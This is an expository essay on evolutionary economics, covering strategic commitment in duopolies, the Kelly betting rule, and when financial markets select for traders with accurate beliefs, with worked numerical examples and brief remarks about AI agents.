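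A rival can't respond to an aim it does not know about. In a large population where nearly every firm makes 30 units, a firm with a hidden aim of making 45 meets opponents who still make 30. It earns 675, while typical firms earn 900. Its opponent earns only 450, but one opponent among thousands hardly changes average earnings. Spite therefore fails here, although it succeeded when the only two firms in a market were competing to survive.

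Heifetz and colleagues showed that biases persist in their overconfidence example even when each firm sees its rival's bias with some random error. They report similar results when firms sometimes cannot see the bias at all, and when firms can send misleading signals at a cost.

Easy deception is a bigger problem. A firm that could fake the secret handshake would let its partner make 22.5 units and then make 33.75 itself, earning 1,139 to the partner's 759. Fakers would spread until the handshake became meaningless. Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that people have limited ways of proving what they want, but that whether others can observe an AI agent's aims is a design choice. Other agents would still need some way to check that an agent follows the instructions it displays.

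### When generosity pays

The duopoly can also show what happens to the first firm if it has generous aims and the second firm maximises profit and knows those aims. Customers' gain, which is the most they would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay, is 1,800 when both firms maximise profit.

| What the first firm maximises | Its output | Rival's output | Its profit | Rival's profit |
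| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own profit | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Its own profit minus the rival's | 45 | 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| Its own profit plus a third of customers' gain | 45 | 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| Its own profit plus all of customers' gain | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own profit plus half the rival's | 18 | 36 | 648 | 1,296 |

A firm that gives customers' gain a third of the weight it gives its own profit earns exactly as much as a spiteful firm, because either kind of firm makes 45 units and the rival reacts only to the output it expects, whatever the motive. Customers' gain rises to about 2,278. The firm earns more than 900 as long as the weight on customers' gain is above zero and below 0.6. At a weight of one, it sells everything at cost and earns nothing.

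The same concern for customers lowers the first firm's profit if the rival doesn't know about it. The rival keeps making 30 units, the first firm makes 42, and the first firm's profit drops to 756. The concern would also lower its profit if the firms sold different products and competed on price, because a rival that knew the firm favoured low prices would cut its own. So the benefit depends on the kind of competition as well as on the aim. Building data centres looks more like a choice of quantity, because it takes years and is hard to reverse, while selling access to a model looks more like price competition, because the price can change overnight.

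In the table, concern for the rival lowers a firm's profit because the rival responds by expanding its output. A gift out of profit doesn't change the rival's output, so, like any other payout, it slows the giver's growth unless it brings in business.

An agent does not have to care about anyone to get the advantage of commitment. A firm that had committed to making 45 units whatever happened would earn the same 1,012.5. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes the general point that once agents can commit to an action regardless of what they believe about the other player, a preference that takes account of others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy. In the duopoly, selection would favour a visible commitment to high output whether or not the firm made it for its customers' sake.

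When agents can choose their partners, they might have another reason to be generous, since others may seek out generous partners. But *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that selfish preferences and efficient preferences can each fail to prevail when agents choose whom to deal with as well as how to act. An AI agent that spends money on people also gains nothing from being able to attract partners unless its potential partners care about that spending or the people can offer something in return.

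## When do markets take wealth from traders with wrong beliefs?

In a duopoly, a firm's aim can raise its profit because its rival reacts to that aim. A trader in a large financial market usually has no such rival, so their wealth depends on how much they save and what they buy. Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and pull prices towards true values. Economists have since used mathematics from gambling to work out when he was right.

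### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money on a fair coin and receives tips that are right 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on every tip maximizes their average wealth, which then grows by 20 percent a bet. But the first wrong tip leaves them with nothing, so the high average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. The chance of ten right tips in a row is only 0.6 percent.

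If the gambler always stakes a fraction f of their wealth, a right tip multiplies it by 1 + f and a wrong one by 1 − f. Over many bets, the logarithm of their wealth grows at an average rate per bet of

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

The long-run growth rate of wealth is highest when f, the fraction of wealth staked on each bet, is 0.2. If 60 of 100 tips are right, a gambler who stakes 20 percent of their wealth on each even-money bet turns 100 into 749. A gambler who stakes 40 percent ends with 78, even though their average wealth across all possible outcomes grows by 8 percent per bet.

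Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy communication line. He proved that when the odds are fair, the fastest rate at which the gambler's wealth can grow equals the rate at which the line transmits information. Choosing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth is now known as the Kelly rule. In 1961 Breiman showed that this is the best long-run strategy both for minimising the expected time to reach a distant target and for maximising wealth after a large fixed number of bets. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) extends the result to investments whose returns follow any pattern, as long as the investor uses the information available at each step.

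### When the odds are prices

In a market, the odds are prices, and they depend on what traders buy. Blume and Easley modelled this in 1992 as a market with one kind of ticket for each possible outcome. A ticket, which economists call an Arrow security, pays out only if its outcome occurs, and traders buy new ones every period. Each trader has a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among the tickets. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the field, gives the main result. If one trader's rule always gives the highest expected logarithmic growth in share of total wealth, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if that trader were alone in the market.

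Among traders who save the same fraction of their wealth, the winning rule is to divide savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. This is the Kelly rule in another form. At even money, putting 60 percent of your wealth on a tip and 40 percent against it turns 100 into 120 if the tip is right and 80 if it is wrong, the same as staking 20 percent on the tip and keeping the rest.

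By "rational", Blume and Easley mean that a trader has correct beliefs and maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much the trader values each possible result. A rational trader in the 1992 model can lose everything to an irrational one. Suppose a fair coin decides each year's harvest, which is twice as large after heads as after tails, and everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth. One trader knows the coin is fair but is more averse to risk than the Kelly rule implies.[^]

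With relative risk aversion of 2 (the Kelly rule corresponds to 1), this trader protects against the lean years by putting between 60 and 67 percent of their savings on tails, depending on prices. A second trader wrongly believes that tails has a probability of 52 percent and puts 52 percent of their savings there. The second trader ends up with all the wealth because their portfolio is closer to the even split, which grows fastest. The first trader has made no mistake, but has accepted slower growth in exchange for safety.

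Real shares pay dividends in many different outcomes. In 2005, Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé studied such assets, comparing simple investment rules that ignore current prices. The winning rule divides money among companies according to each one's expected share of all dividends. A company expected to pay 30 percent of all dividends gets 30 percent of the investor's money, whatever its shares cost. Blume and Easley report that this rule drives out the others if everyone saves at the same rate and no other investor ends up holding the same mix of shares as the whole market. In 2006, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé proved that the rule is evolutionarily stable, so a few newcomers with a different rule cannot spread. If share prices reflect any other rule, some newcomer can increase their share of the market's wealth even if they start with very little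 money.

### When traders choose how much to save

The cautious trader in the harvest example loses because everyone has to save the same fraction. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) lets traders choose how much to save. It shows that if they all have the same discount factor, those who predict accurately take the wealth of those who do not, and prices come to reflect correct beliefs.

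Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general result for economies that meet two conditions. Total consumption stays within fixed limits, and nobody could be made better off, judged by their own beliefs, without making somebody else worse off. Complete markets, where traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event, meet the second condition.

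Blume and Easley explain the intuition in their dictionary survey. Suppose one trader thinks a coin lands heads half the time and another thinks 60 percent of the time. Each is certain that the long-run frequency will match their own figure, so each thinks it impossible to get the endless sequences of tosses that the other expects. Each will therefore gladly sell all their consumption in the other's sequences and buy more in their own. Only one can be right about the sequence that actually happens, and that trader ends up owning the consumption in it.

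### Deriving the survival index

To see how patience and accuracy combine, take a history h, such as the results of the first t tosses. Let pᵢ(h) be the probability that trader i gave to that history at the start, βᵢ the trader's discount factor, and q(h) the starting price of one unit of consumption in h. The trader's marginal utility, uᵢ′(cᵢ), is the value to them of a little more consumption when they already consume cᵢ. They buy consumption in h until

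βᵢᵗ × pᵢ(h) × uᵢ′(cᵢ) = kᵢ × q(h)

where kᵢ is a constant that depends on how wealthy the trader is. The left side is what a little more consumption in h is worth to them at the start, after allowing for the wait and for the chance that h never happens.

Trader j faces the same price, so dividing one trader's equation by the other's removes q(h):

uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = K × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × pⱼ(h)/pᵢ(h)

K is another constant. If we weight each trader's marginal utility by their patience and the probability they gave to what happened, the ratio between the traders' weighted marginal utilities never changes.

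Now suppose that each outcome s has the same true probability P(s) in every period, whatever happened before, and that trader i believes the probability is Pᵢ(s). In a long history, each outcome occurs about as often as its true probability implies. The cost of wrong beliefs, per period, is then the relative entropy

Iᵢ = sum over all outcomes of P(s) × log(P(s)/Pᵢ(s))

This measures how far the trader's beliefs lie from the truth, and is zero if they are correct. Taking logarithms of the ratio of marginal utilities and dividing by t gives a quantity that tends to sⱼ − sᵢ, where

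sᵢ = log βᵢ − Iᵢ

is trader i's survival index.

If trader i has the lower index, the ratio grows without limit. Total consumption is limited, so trader i's consumption tends to zero, for the same reason that impatient firm owners vanish. Every trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

### A fair coin

Take a fair coin and a trader who believes that heads has a probability of 0.6. Their relative entropy is

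0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Suppose this trader and an accurate one are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, the preferences that lead to the Kelly rule. Each head multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's consumption to the accurate trader's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96, so with equal numbers of each, the ratio halves about every 34 tosses. If the two start out equal, the mistaken trader still has a 14 percent chance of being ahead by luck after 100 tosses and a 2 percent chance after 400.

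The result can change if the accurate trader is less patient.

| Believed probability of heads | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0 | −0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | −0.0305 | 0 | −0.0305 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |

An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.97 almost ties with the mistaken trader, whose discount factor is 0.99. If the accurate trader's discount factor is 0.96, its share of wealth shrinks to zero, and the price of a bet on heads settles at 0.6, the probability the mistaken trader assigns to heads. Accurate traders are therefore sure to end up with the wealth only if they are patient enough.

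Traders lose little from small errors. A trader who puts the chance of heads at 0.55 loses only about 0.005 a toss, a quarter of what they would lose if the error were twice as large. But a trader who is certain that something cannot happen, and bets accordingly, loses everything the first time it does.

### What the market learns

If traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, the price of a ticket on heads, ignoring interest, is the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. If the accurate trader and the one who believes 0.6 start with equal wealth, the price is 0.55. After one head, the mistaken trader holds 54.5 percent of the wealth and the price rises to about 0.555. A statistician who started out thinking the two beliefs equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule after each toss would get the same figures. Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian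 learner, with shares of wealth in place of probabilities.

The price in this market settles on the least wrong trader's belief, just as a Bayesian who considers only wrong theories settles on the least wrong one. Suppose the only two traders put a fair coin's chance of heads at 0.45 and 0.6. If they start with equal wealth, the price starts at their average, 0.525. But the first trader is more accurate and gradually takes the second one's wealth, so the price moves to 0.45, which is twice as far from the truth. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the general problem, which is that selecting the most accurate trader destroys any accuracy that came from opposite biases cancelling out. The paper finds conditions under which the crowd can stay wise, in a model where some traders' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus.

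### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index does not depend on how much a trader dislikes risk. The utility function appears only on the left side of the equation, in the ratio of marginal utilities, and a trader whose marginal utility rises without limit must be consuming less and less, whatever the function's shape. This argument requires marginal utility to become infinite as consumption approaches zero, which Blume and Easley assume for every trader.

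In the harvest example, if the two traders are equally patient and choose their own savings, the cautious trader survives and the one with wrong beliefs vanishes. Caution affects both which tickets a trader buys and how much they save, but in the long run the two effects on growth offset each other. The index also doesn't depend on what a trader spends their consumption on, so an AI agent that spends on people has the same index as an equally patient and accurate one that does not.

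Risk aversion does affect how fast losing traders decline, because more cautious traders bet less on their mistaken beliefs. A trader's consumption shrinks at a rate equal to their relative entropy divided by their relative risk aversion when they face an accurate and equally patient trader who ends up with nearly everything. For the trader who believes 0.6, consumption halves every 34 tosses with logarithmic utility, but every 68 if their risk aversion is 2.

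*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) uses this to show that a newcomer can reverse the ranking of two other traders. The first believes that heads has a probability of 0.6 and has logarithmic utility, while the second believes 0.7 and has a risk aversion of 5. If they are alone in the market, the first ends up with all the wealth, because 0.6 is closer to the truth. If an accurate trader joins, the first trader's wealth halves every 34 tosses and the second's only every 40. The second therefore ends up far richer than the first despite being less accurate, though both have almost nothing.

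### Traders who learn

So far each trader's beliefs have stayed the same. Suppose instead that a trader begins by thinking every probability of heads equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule after each toss. This learner ends up with correct beliefs but loses wealth through the errors made along the way.

A third trader knows from the start that the coin is fair. This informed trader, the learner and the stubborn trader who always believes 0.6 are equally patient, have logarithmic utility and begin with the same consumption. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the learner and the stubborn trader each consume about an eighth as much as the informed trader. After 10,000 tosses, again half of them heads, the learner consumes about an eightieth as much as the informed trader, while the stubborn trader's consumption is negligible.

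The learner's losses grow with the logarithm of time, and they are larger if there is more to learn. In the long run, the logarithm of the gap between a Bayesian's forecast and the true probability of the whole history grows like

(d/2) × log t

where d is the number of unknown quantities the trader has to estimate. Suppose traders bet on football matches that end in a win, a draw or a loss. One already knows that a quarter of matches are draws and has to estimate one number, while another has to estimate two. Both learn the right probabilities, but the second trader's consumption relative to the first's shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of matches. After a hundred times as many matches, it is about a tenth of what it was. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that the trader with more to estimate vanishes, if both are equally patient and neither has ruled out the truth.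 Keeping an open mind about things that turn out not to matter is costly.

Patience can still outweigh the cost of learning, because the advantage from a higher discount factor grows by the same amount every period, while each period's loss from learning gets smaller. If the coin learner's discount factor is 0.99 and the informed trader's is 0.98, the learner overtakes the informed trader after about 250 tosses split evenly between heads and tails.

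Theorem 8, one of the 2006 theorems on learning, was wrong. It stated a condition under which a trader must vanish, based on comparing the traders' expected forecast errors, summed over time. Massari (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*. Massari's 2017 paper explains that this comparison can mislead only if the gap between two traders grows more slowly than in proportion to time. The error does not affect the survival index or the coin example, because a difference in the index produces a gap that grows in proportion to time.

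His 2017 paper also gives a simple example. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly. One trader always puts the chance of heads at one third, and another always puts it at two thirds. A third trader copies whichever of them is richer and, when they are equally rich, uses the average of their beliefs, which is the correct figure of one half. The third trader vanishes. The 2006 theorem implies that this trader would instead take over, because its forecasts are never worse than the others' and are sometimes exactly right.

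Suppose all three start with equal wealth and the coin lands heads and then tails. The trader who believes heads has a probability of 2/3 gave this sequence a probability of 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, and so did the other trader. The follower used 1/2 for the first toss and then copied the new leader just before the leader lost, so the follower gave the sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, which is three quarters of 2/9. The follower loses another quarter relative to the leader each time the two traders draw level and separate again, and with a fair coin this keeps happening forever. After ten rounds, the follower's wealth relative to the leader's is about 6 percent of what it was at the start.

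Comparing the follower with one rival at a time would miss this, because the follower is repeatedly ahead of whichever rival is currently behind. Massari's test compares each trader with the whole market. When all traders are equally patient, a trader vanishes if and only if their beliefs are less accurate than those of a Bayesian who starts by giving some weight to every trader's beliefs.

### When the highest index is not enough

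If two traders tie for the highest index, neither has a steady advantage, and luck decides who is richer at any time. Suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin, and one puts the chance of heads at 0.4 while the other puts it at 0.6. Each head multiplies the second trader's wealth relative to the first's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. Over an endless run of tosses, each trader repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the wealth, and the price keeps moving between about 0.4 and about 0.6.

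*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish if there are at least four possible outcomes. For example, four traders might face a fair four-sided die, each believing that a different face has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, while a fifth trader has correct beliefs. All five have the same index if the four mistaken traders have a discount factor of 0.99 and the accurate one has about 0.942.

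With logarithmic utility, a mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's doubles for each time their favourite face has come up beyond its expected quarter of the throws, and halves for each time it falls short. The accurate trader can therefore have a sizeable share of the wealth only when all four counts are close to their expected values. As the throws go on, the counts drift further from those values, even though each face's share of the throws tends to a quarter. With two or three outcomes, the counts would keep returning close to their expected values, however rarely. With four or more, they eventually drift away for good, so some mistaken trader is always far richer than the accurate trader, whose share of the wealth shrinks to nothing. Prices then never settle near the true probabilities.

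Exact ties are unlikely, but a near tie can behave like one for a very long time. The trader who believes the probability is 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.99 has an index about two millionths below that of the accurate trader, whose discount factor is 0.97. Each toss moves their relative wealth up or down by about 20 percent. The accurate trader's advantage would take about nine billion tosses to become as large as the typical effect of luck.

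## How do traders with wrong beliefs survive, and how slow is selection?

The survival index determines who keeps their wealth in an economy where traders can bet on every event, total consumption stays within fixed limits and preferences take a standard form. Each of these conditions fails in some real markets. When one fails, traders with wrong beliefs can keep their wealth, and sometimes take everyone else's. Even when all the conditions hold, accurate traders may need centuries to win the wealth of less accurate ones.

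### Earning more by taking more risk

Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes a market in which they earn more on average than accurate investors. The market has two assets that pay the same certain dividend. People can always exchange the safe asset for goods at a price of 1. The other asset, which I will call shares, is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what people will pay. Investors buy when they are young and have to sell when they are old. Noise traders misjudge the next share price by a random amount, and on average they guess too high.

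The only risk in holding shares comes from the noise traders' changing moods. An accurate investor who buys shares cheaply may have to sell when noise traders have become even gloomier, so accurate investors don't buy enough to bring the price up to 1. Noise traders hold more shares and collect most of the reward for a risk they created themselves. Their average advantage is

m − (1 + r)² × (m² + v) / (2 × a × n × v)

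where m is their average error, v the variance of their errors, r the dividend, a everyone's aversion to risk and n the noise traders' share of all investors.

Suppose a period lasts a generation and r is 1, m is 0.2, v is 0.04, a is 50 and n is 0.5. Shares then sell for 0.85 on average. A noise trader holds 1.4 shares on average and an accurate investor holds 0.6. Each share earns 0.15 more than the safe asset, so the noise trader's extra 0.8 shares bring in 0.12. But noise traders buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high, which costs them 0.08 and leaves them 0.04 ahead of accurate investors.

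With these numbers, noise traders earn more only if they make up over 40 percent of investors. A smaller group creates less risk, so accurate investors bet more heavily against it. If a few new investors in each generation copy whichever group has just earned more, noise traders tend to take over if they start above 40 percent and disappear if they start below it. If dividends are also uncertain, noise traders' expected share stays above some positive level in the long run. But if newcomers instead compare how satisfied earlier investors were, which accounts for risk, noise traders almost disappear.

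Traders can earn a higher average return and still go broke, as a gambler can by staking everything on each tip. De Long and colleagues warned that their noise traders might be "poor virtually for certain" in the long run. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1991) shows that noise traders who underestimate risk can, with a probability close to one, end up with a high share of total wealth.

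Blume and Easley object that the 1991 model takes prices as given, so the two groups never really trade with each other. If noise traders came to own most of the market, their demand would move prices, and accurate traders might profit from the mispricing.

They also reject the argument that noise traders can thrive as a group even though most of them do badly. To see the argument, suppose each trader repeatedly bets all their wealth at even money on their own coin, which lands heads 60 percent of the time. An accurate trader puts 60 percent on heads and the rest on tails, while a noise trader puts 80 percent on heads and the rest on tails. The noise traders' average wealth grows by 12 percent a bet, compared with 4 percent for accurate traders. But a typical noise trader's wealth shrinks by 8 percent a bet, while a typical accurate trader's grows by 2 percent.

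After 100 bets, more than nine tenths of the noise traders' expected wealth comes from the chance of winning at least 80 times, and only about one trader in 60,000 is that lucky. A group of a few hundred probably has no such trader, so the whole group is poor. Blume and Easley conclude that the group survives only if the number of traders is infinite. They are right about the long run, but lucky members can keep up the group's total wealth for a while. After 20 bets, more than nine tenths of expected wealth comes from the chance of winning at least 15 times, and about one trader in eight wins that often.

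In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004), traders with accurate beliefs and traders with wrong ones both affect prices. They invest for a long time and consume only at the end. If everyone's relative risk aversion is 2 and the economy's growth has a volatility of 15 percent a year, an optimist who overestimates growth by less than 4.5 percentage points ends up with all the wealth, while pessimists and more extreme optimists end up with none. Traders with accurate beliefs invest too cautiously to grow their wealth as fast as they could, and moderate optimism offsets some of that caution.

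Reasoning that holds prices fixed would overstate how well extreme optimists do. At the prices accurate traders set, an optimist who overestimates growth by 6.75 points and has lost nearly everything would seem to do best by borrowing to put 2.5 times their wealth into shares. Their wealth would then grow faster than that of the accurate traders. But the optimist also expects a boom, after which optimists will own much of the market and returns will be poor. To prepare for it, they put four times their wealth into shares for the first 60 percent of the economy's life. At that level of borrowing, their typical wealth stops growing.

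The success of moderate optimists depends on nobody consuming until the end. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) uses a model where traders consume along the way. When traders have the same preferences, those with accurate forecasts win again if either total consumption or relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits.

### When nobody can bet against the optimist

In complete markets, accurate traders win by taking the other side of mistaken bets. Blume and Easley constructed an example with only one asset, where this is impossible. Two traders start with equal wealth, have no other income and buy the asset from a third trader. The asset is certain to double their money each period. One of the two knows this, while the other is sure it will triple their money.

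In this example, savings double each period. The accurate trader knows this, but the optimist expects them to triple. The two are equally patient, and both have a relative risk aversion of one half, which makes people save more when they expect a higher return. With a discount factor of about 0.35, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. If each starts with 100, the accurate trader consumes 75 and has 50 in the next period. The optimist consumes 62.5, expects to have 112.5 and gets 75. The optimist never learns, so their wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. After ten periods, the accurate trader has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth.

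The accurate trader has made no mistake, because at that level of impatience a doubling isn't worth more waiting. They also know the optimist is wrong but can't profit from it. If they could sell a ticket that paid only when the asset tripled, the optimist would buy it and lose money. But because both traders are certain, they would want to bet without limit. Blume and Easley gave each trader some doubt in a more complicated version from 2006, in which the optimist vanishes once the missing tickets are available.

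Optimism helps here only because it raises saving. With a relative risk aversion of 2, people save less when they expect a higher return, so the optimist in the same example would lose. With logarithmic utility, the expected return does not affect saving. This fits Sandroni's result, reported by Blume and Easley, that accurate traders with logarithmic utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets.

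Optimists can also discourage others from saving by bidding up the price of an asset. This lowers the asset's true return, which gives accurate traders more reason to spend now. In a 2006 model by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, people can hold only money and one risky asset. Blume and Easley report that the market in this model commonly drives somebody out, but beliefs do not determine whom.

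### Growth, caution and waiting

Risk aversion drops out of the survival index only if total consumption has fixed limits. In an economy that keeps growing, Blume and Easley show that the index for traders with constant relative risk aversion becomes, apart from a term that is the same for everyone,

log β − I − R × g

where log β − I is the original index, R the trader's relative risk aversion and g the growth rate of total consumption.

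Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and traders bet on one fair coin toss a year. A trader who puts the chance of heads at 0.6 and has a risk aversion of 1 has a penalty of 0.0204 for the error and 0.02 for growth (risk aversion times the growth rate), or about 0.04 in total. An equally patient, accurate trader with a risk aversion of 3 has a penalty of 0.06, all of it for growth. The mistaken trader ends up with everything because their total penalty is lower.

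Under standard preferences, people who dislike risk also dislike having much less in some years than in others. When they expect to be richer later, they want to spend more now, so they save less. This would happen even in an economy without risk, so Blume and Easley think it is misleading to attribute the effect to risk aversion. If everyone has the same preferences, the growth term cancels out and the accurate trader wins. But Yan (2008) found in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate.

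*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) adds learning to a model of a growing economy. Traders estimate the growth rate from past output and a public signal. A trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much, because selection favours the smaller error.

In all these models, one number controls both a trader's aversion to risk and their willingness to postpone spending. Real people may hate risk and still be happy to postpone spending when the return is good. In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2013) used preferences that separate the two and found conditions under which accurate and mistaken traders both survive, and others under which the less accurate trader dominates. QuantEcon's lecture on this work, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics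 under Recursive Preferences*, attributes the outcome to three channels.

An optimist holds more shares, so their wealth grows faster if shares earn more than safe assets on average. But betting on a mistaken belief makes wealth more volatile, which slows its typical growth. The remaining influence on wealth is saving. A trader with little wealth faces prices that mostly reflect other people's beliefs, so many assets seem to them like bargains. If they are willing enough to postpone spending, they save more to take advantage of those prices.

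A textbook formula for spending out of wealth gives an idea of the size of this effect. If a trader discounts the future at 3 percent a year and postpones 1.5 percent of their spending for each 1 percent rise in the reward for waiting, then a rise in their expected return, after allowing for risk, from 4 to 6 percent cuts their spending from 2.5 to 1.5 percent of wealth a year. That adds a percentage point to the annual growth of their wealth, whether or not the expectation is correct. If they postponed only 0.5 percent, they would respond to the same rise by spending more.

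An accurate trader who has become poor also sees bargains when mistaken traders set prices, so saving can help either side recover, and both can survive indefinitely. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) combines similar preferences with limits on borrowing, and traders with wrong beliefs also survive in its simulations.

### Influence without wealth

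Friedman and Fama cared about which traders survive mainly because they wanted to know whether prices are right. Kogan and colleagues showed that a trader can affect prices even after losing almost everything.

In their simplest example, a company pays a single dividend between 0 and 1, with high dividends more likely than low ones, and a bond always pays 1. If one accurate investor with logarithmic utility owns everything, the company is worth half as much as the bond. A second trader then buys 99 percent of the dividend in the outcomes where it is below 0.01, which have a total probability of one in 10,000, and a small fixed amount in all other outcomes. This trader needs only 3 percent of total wealth to lower the company's value to about a quarter of the bond's. A trader who does the same for dividends below 0.001 needs 0.3 percent and has almost the same effect.

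In those outcomes, the accurate investor would have almost nothing left and would pay a lot for a little more. The bond still pays in full while the company pays almost nothing, so the bond becomes much more valuable relative to the company.

This kind of influence can last. In another of their examples, a pessimist begins with half of all wealth and thinks the economy grows by 0.5 percent a year when it really grows by 5 percent. Both traders have logarithmic utility and consume only at the end of 400 years. By year 150, the pessimist typically has about 0.1 percent of the wealth. But shares still offer about three times as much extra return per unit of risk as they would without the pessimist, who is still betting on a terrible final outcome.

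The error and the horizon are both extreme, so we can infer little about actual stock markets from the size of the effect. The distinction between wealth and influence applies more generally. Kogan and colleagues (2009) found that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much their share of consumption fluctuates, rather than on how large it is.

Blume and Easley describe a 2008 model by Scott Condie of traders who are unsure of the odds and choose whatever does best in the worst case they consider possible. If total wealth carries no risk, these traders can survive alongside accurate ones by refusing to bet, but then they have no effect on prices. If total wealth is risky and the true odds lie well within the range they consider, they do not survive.

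### Paying to be right

The discussion so far has assumed that accurate beliefs are free. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices revealed everything informed traders knew, nobody would gain by paying for research, and prices would then have nothing to reveal. So if research costs money, traders will pay for it only if prices leave out some of what they learn.

Uninformed traders give up some profit but save the cost of research. If research adds 1 percentage point to a fund's annual growth but costs 1 percent of its assets each year, a fund that does no research grows just as fast. Blume and Easley report that uninformed traders do not vanish in a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information.

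Cheaper research should therefore favour informed traders, but it may not eliminate the others. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) divides traders into those who are disciplined and those who follow emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders do better when there are more mistakes to exploit. When disciplined traders are common, they keep prices close to true values and make trading easier, which helps the others.

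In Zhang's main example, both types of trader start with a growth rate of 1, and discipline costs 0.4 more on that scale than trading by rule of thumb. The market settles with 37.5 percent of traders disciplined. If AI made the two approaches cost the same, that share would rise to 62.5 percent. Rule-of-thumb traders would disappear only if discipline cost 0.6 less than their approach. Zhang assumes these costs and benefits instead of deriving them from trades and prices, so the example shows only that the two types could coexist. He also considers a case where each type harms the other, which he thinks could happen when many automated traders use similar data and models. In that case, one type takes over the whole market, and the starting mix determines which.

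### Newcomers and conformists

Selection may also never finish because new mistaken traders keep arriving, even if each one loses their money. De Long and colleagues call this the P.T. Barnum rule that "a noise trader is born every minute".

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) examines which ways of interpreting news survive in a population like this. In each period, one of two states occurs at random, and each agent receives a noisy signal about it. The agents carry their old beliefs forward as if the state never changed, so many become too confident. Conformists give each signal more or less weight, whichever brings them closer to the population's average belief. From time to time, newcomers of random types replace some agents, usually the less accurate ones.

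Conformists became the largest group in every version that Innocenti and Rozzi simulated, ahead even of agents who knew exactly how reliable the signals were. The average belief is steadier than any one agent's, and it stays fairly close to the truth because inaccurate agents keep leaving. Agents who follow a crowd can therefore survive, although the trader in Massari's example who copied whoever was richest did vanish. Innocenti and Rozzi's conformists still use their own information, and the crowd affects only how they interpret it. The other types also survived, but random newcomers made that almost inevitable. The agents never trade, so the simulations don't show whether conformists would keep their money in a market.

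### How long selection takes

When investors all have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs about economic growth cannot survive in the limit, but Yan found with realistic numbers that selection is "excessively slow". The logarithmic version of Kogan and colleagues' model shows why. If a trader misjudges the economy's growth rate by e and its volatility is σ, their typical wealth relative to an accurate trader's shrinks each year at the rate

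½ × (e/σ)²

The table applies this formula with a volatility of 15 percent a year, to a mistaken trader who starts with half the wealth.

| Error in the growth rate | Years until relative wealth halves | Years until the trader has 5 percent of all wealth | Chance of being ahead after 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 312 | 1,325 | 37 percent |
| 2 percentage points | 78 | 331 | 25 percent |
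| 5 percentage points | 12 | 53 | 5 percent |

An error of 1 percentage point a year is large. Over a century, it is the difference between an economy that grows sevenfold and one that grows almost twentyfold. Yet a trader who makes this error still has more than a one in three chance of being richer than an accurate rival after a century.

Selection is slow here for the same reason the error is hard to detect. With a volatility of 15 percent, an estimate of the average growth rate from 100 years of data has about a one-in-three chance of being off by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Traders win or lose according to the same data, so the market can't separate accurate traders from mistaken ones much faster than a statistician could. Traders' caution slows selection further, as it does when they bet on coin tosses.

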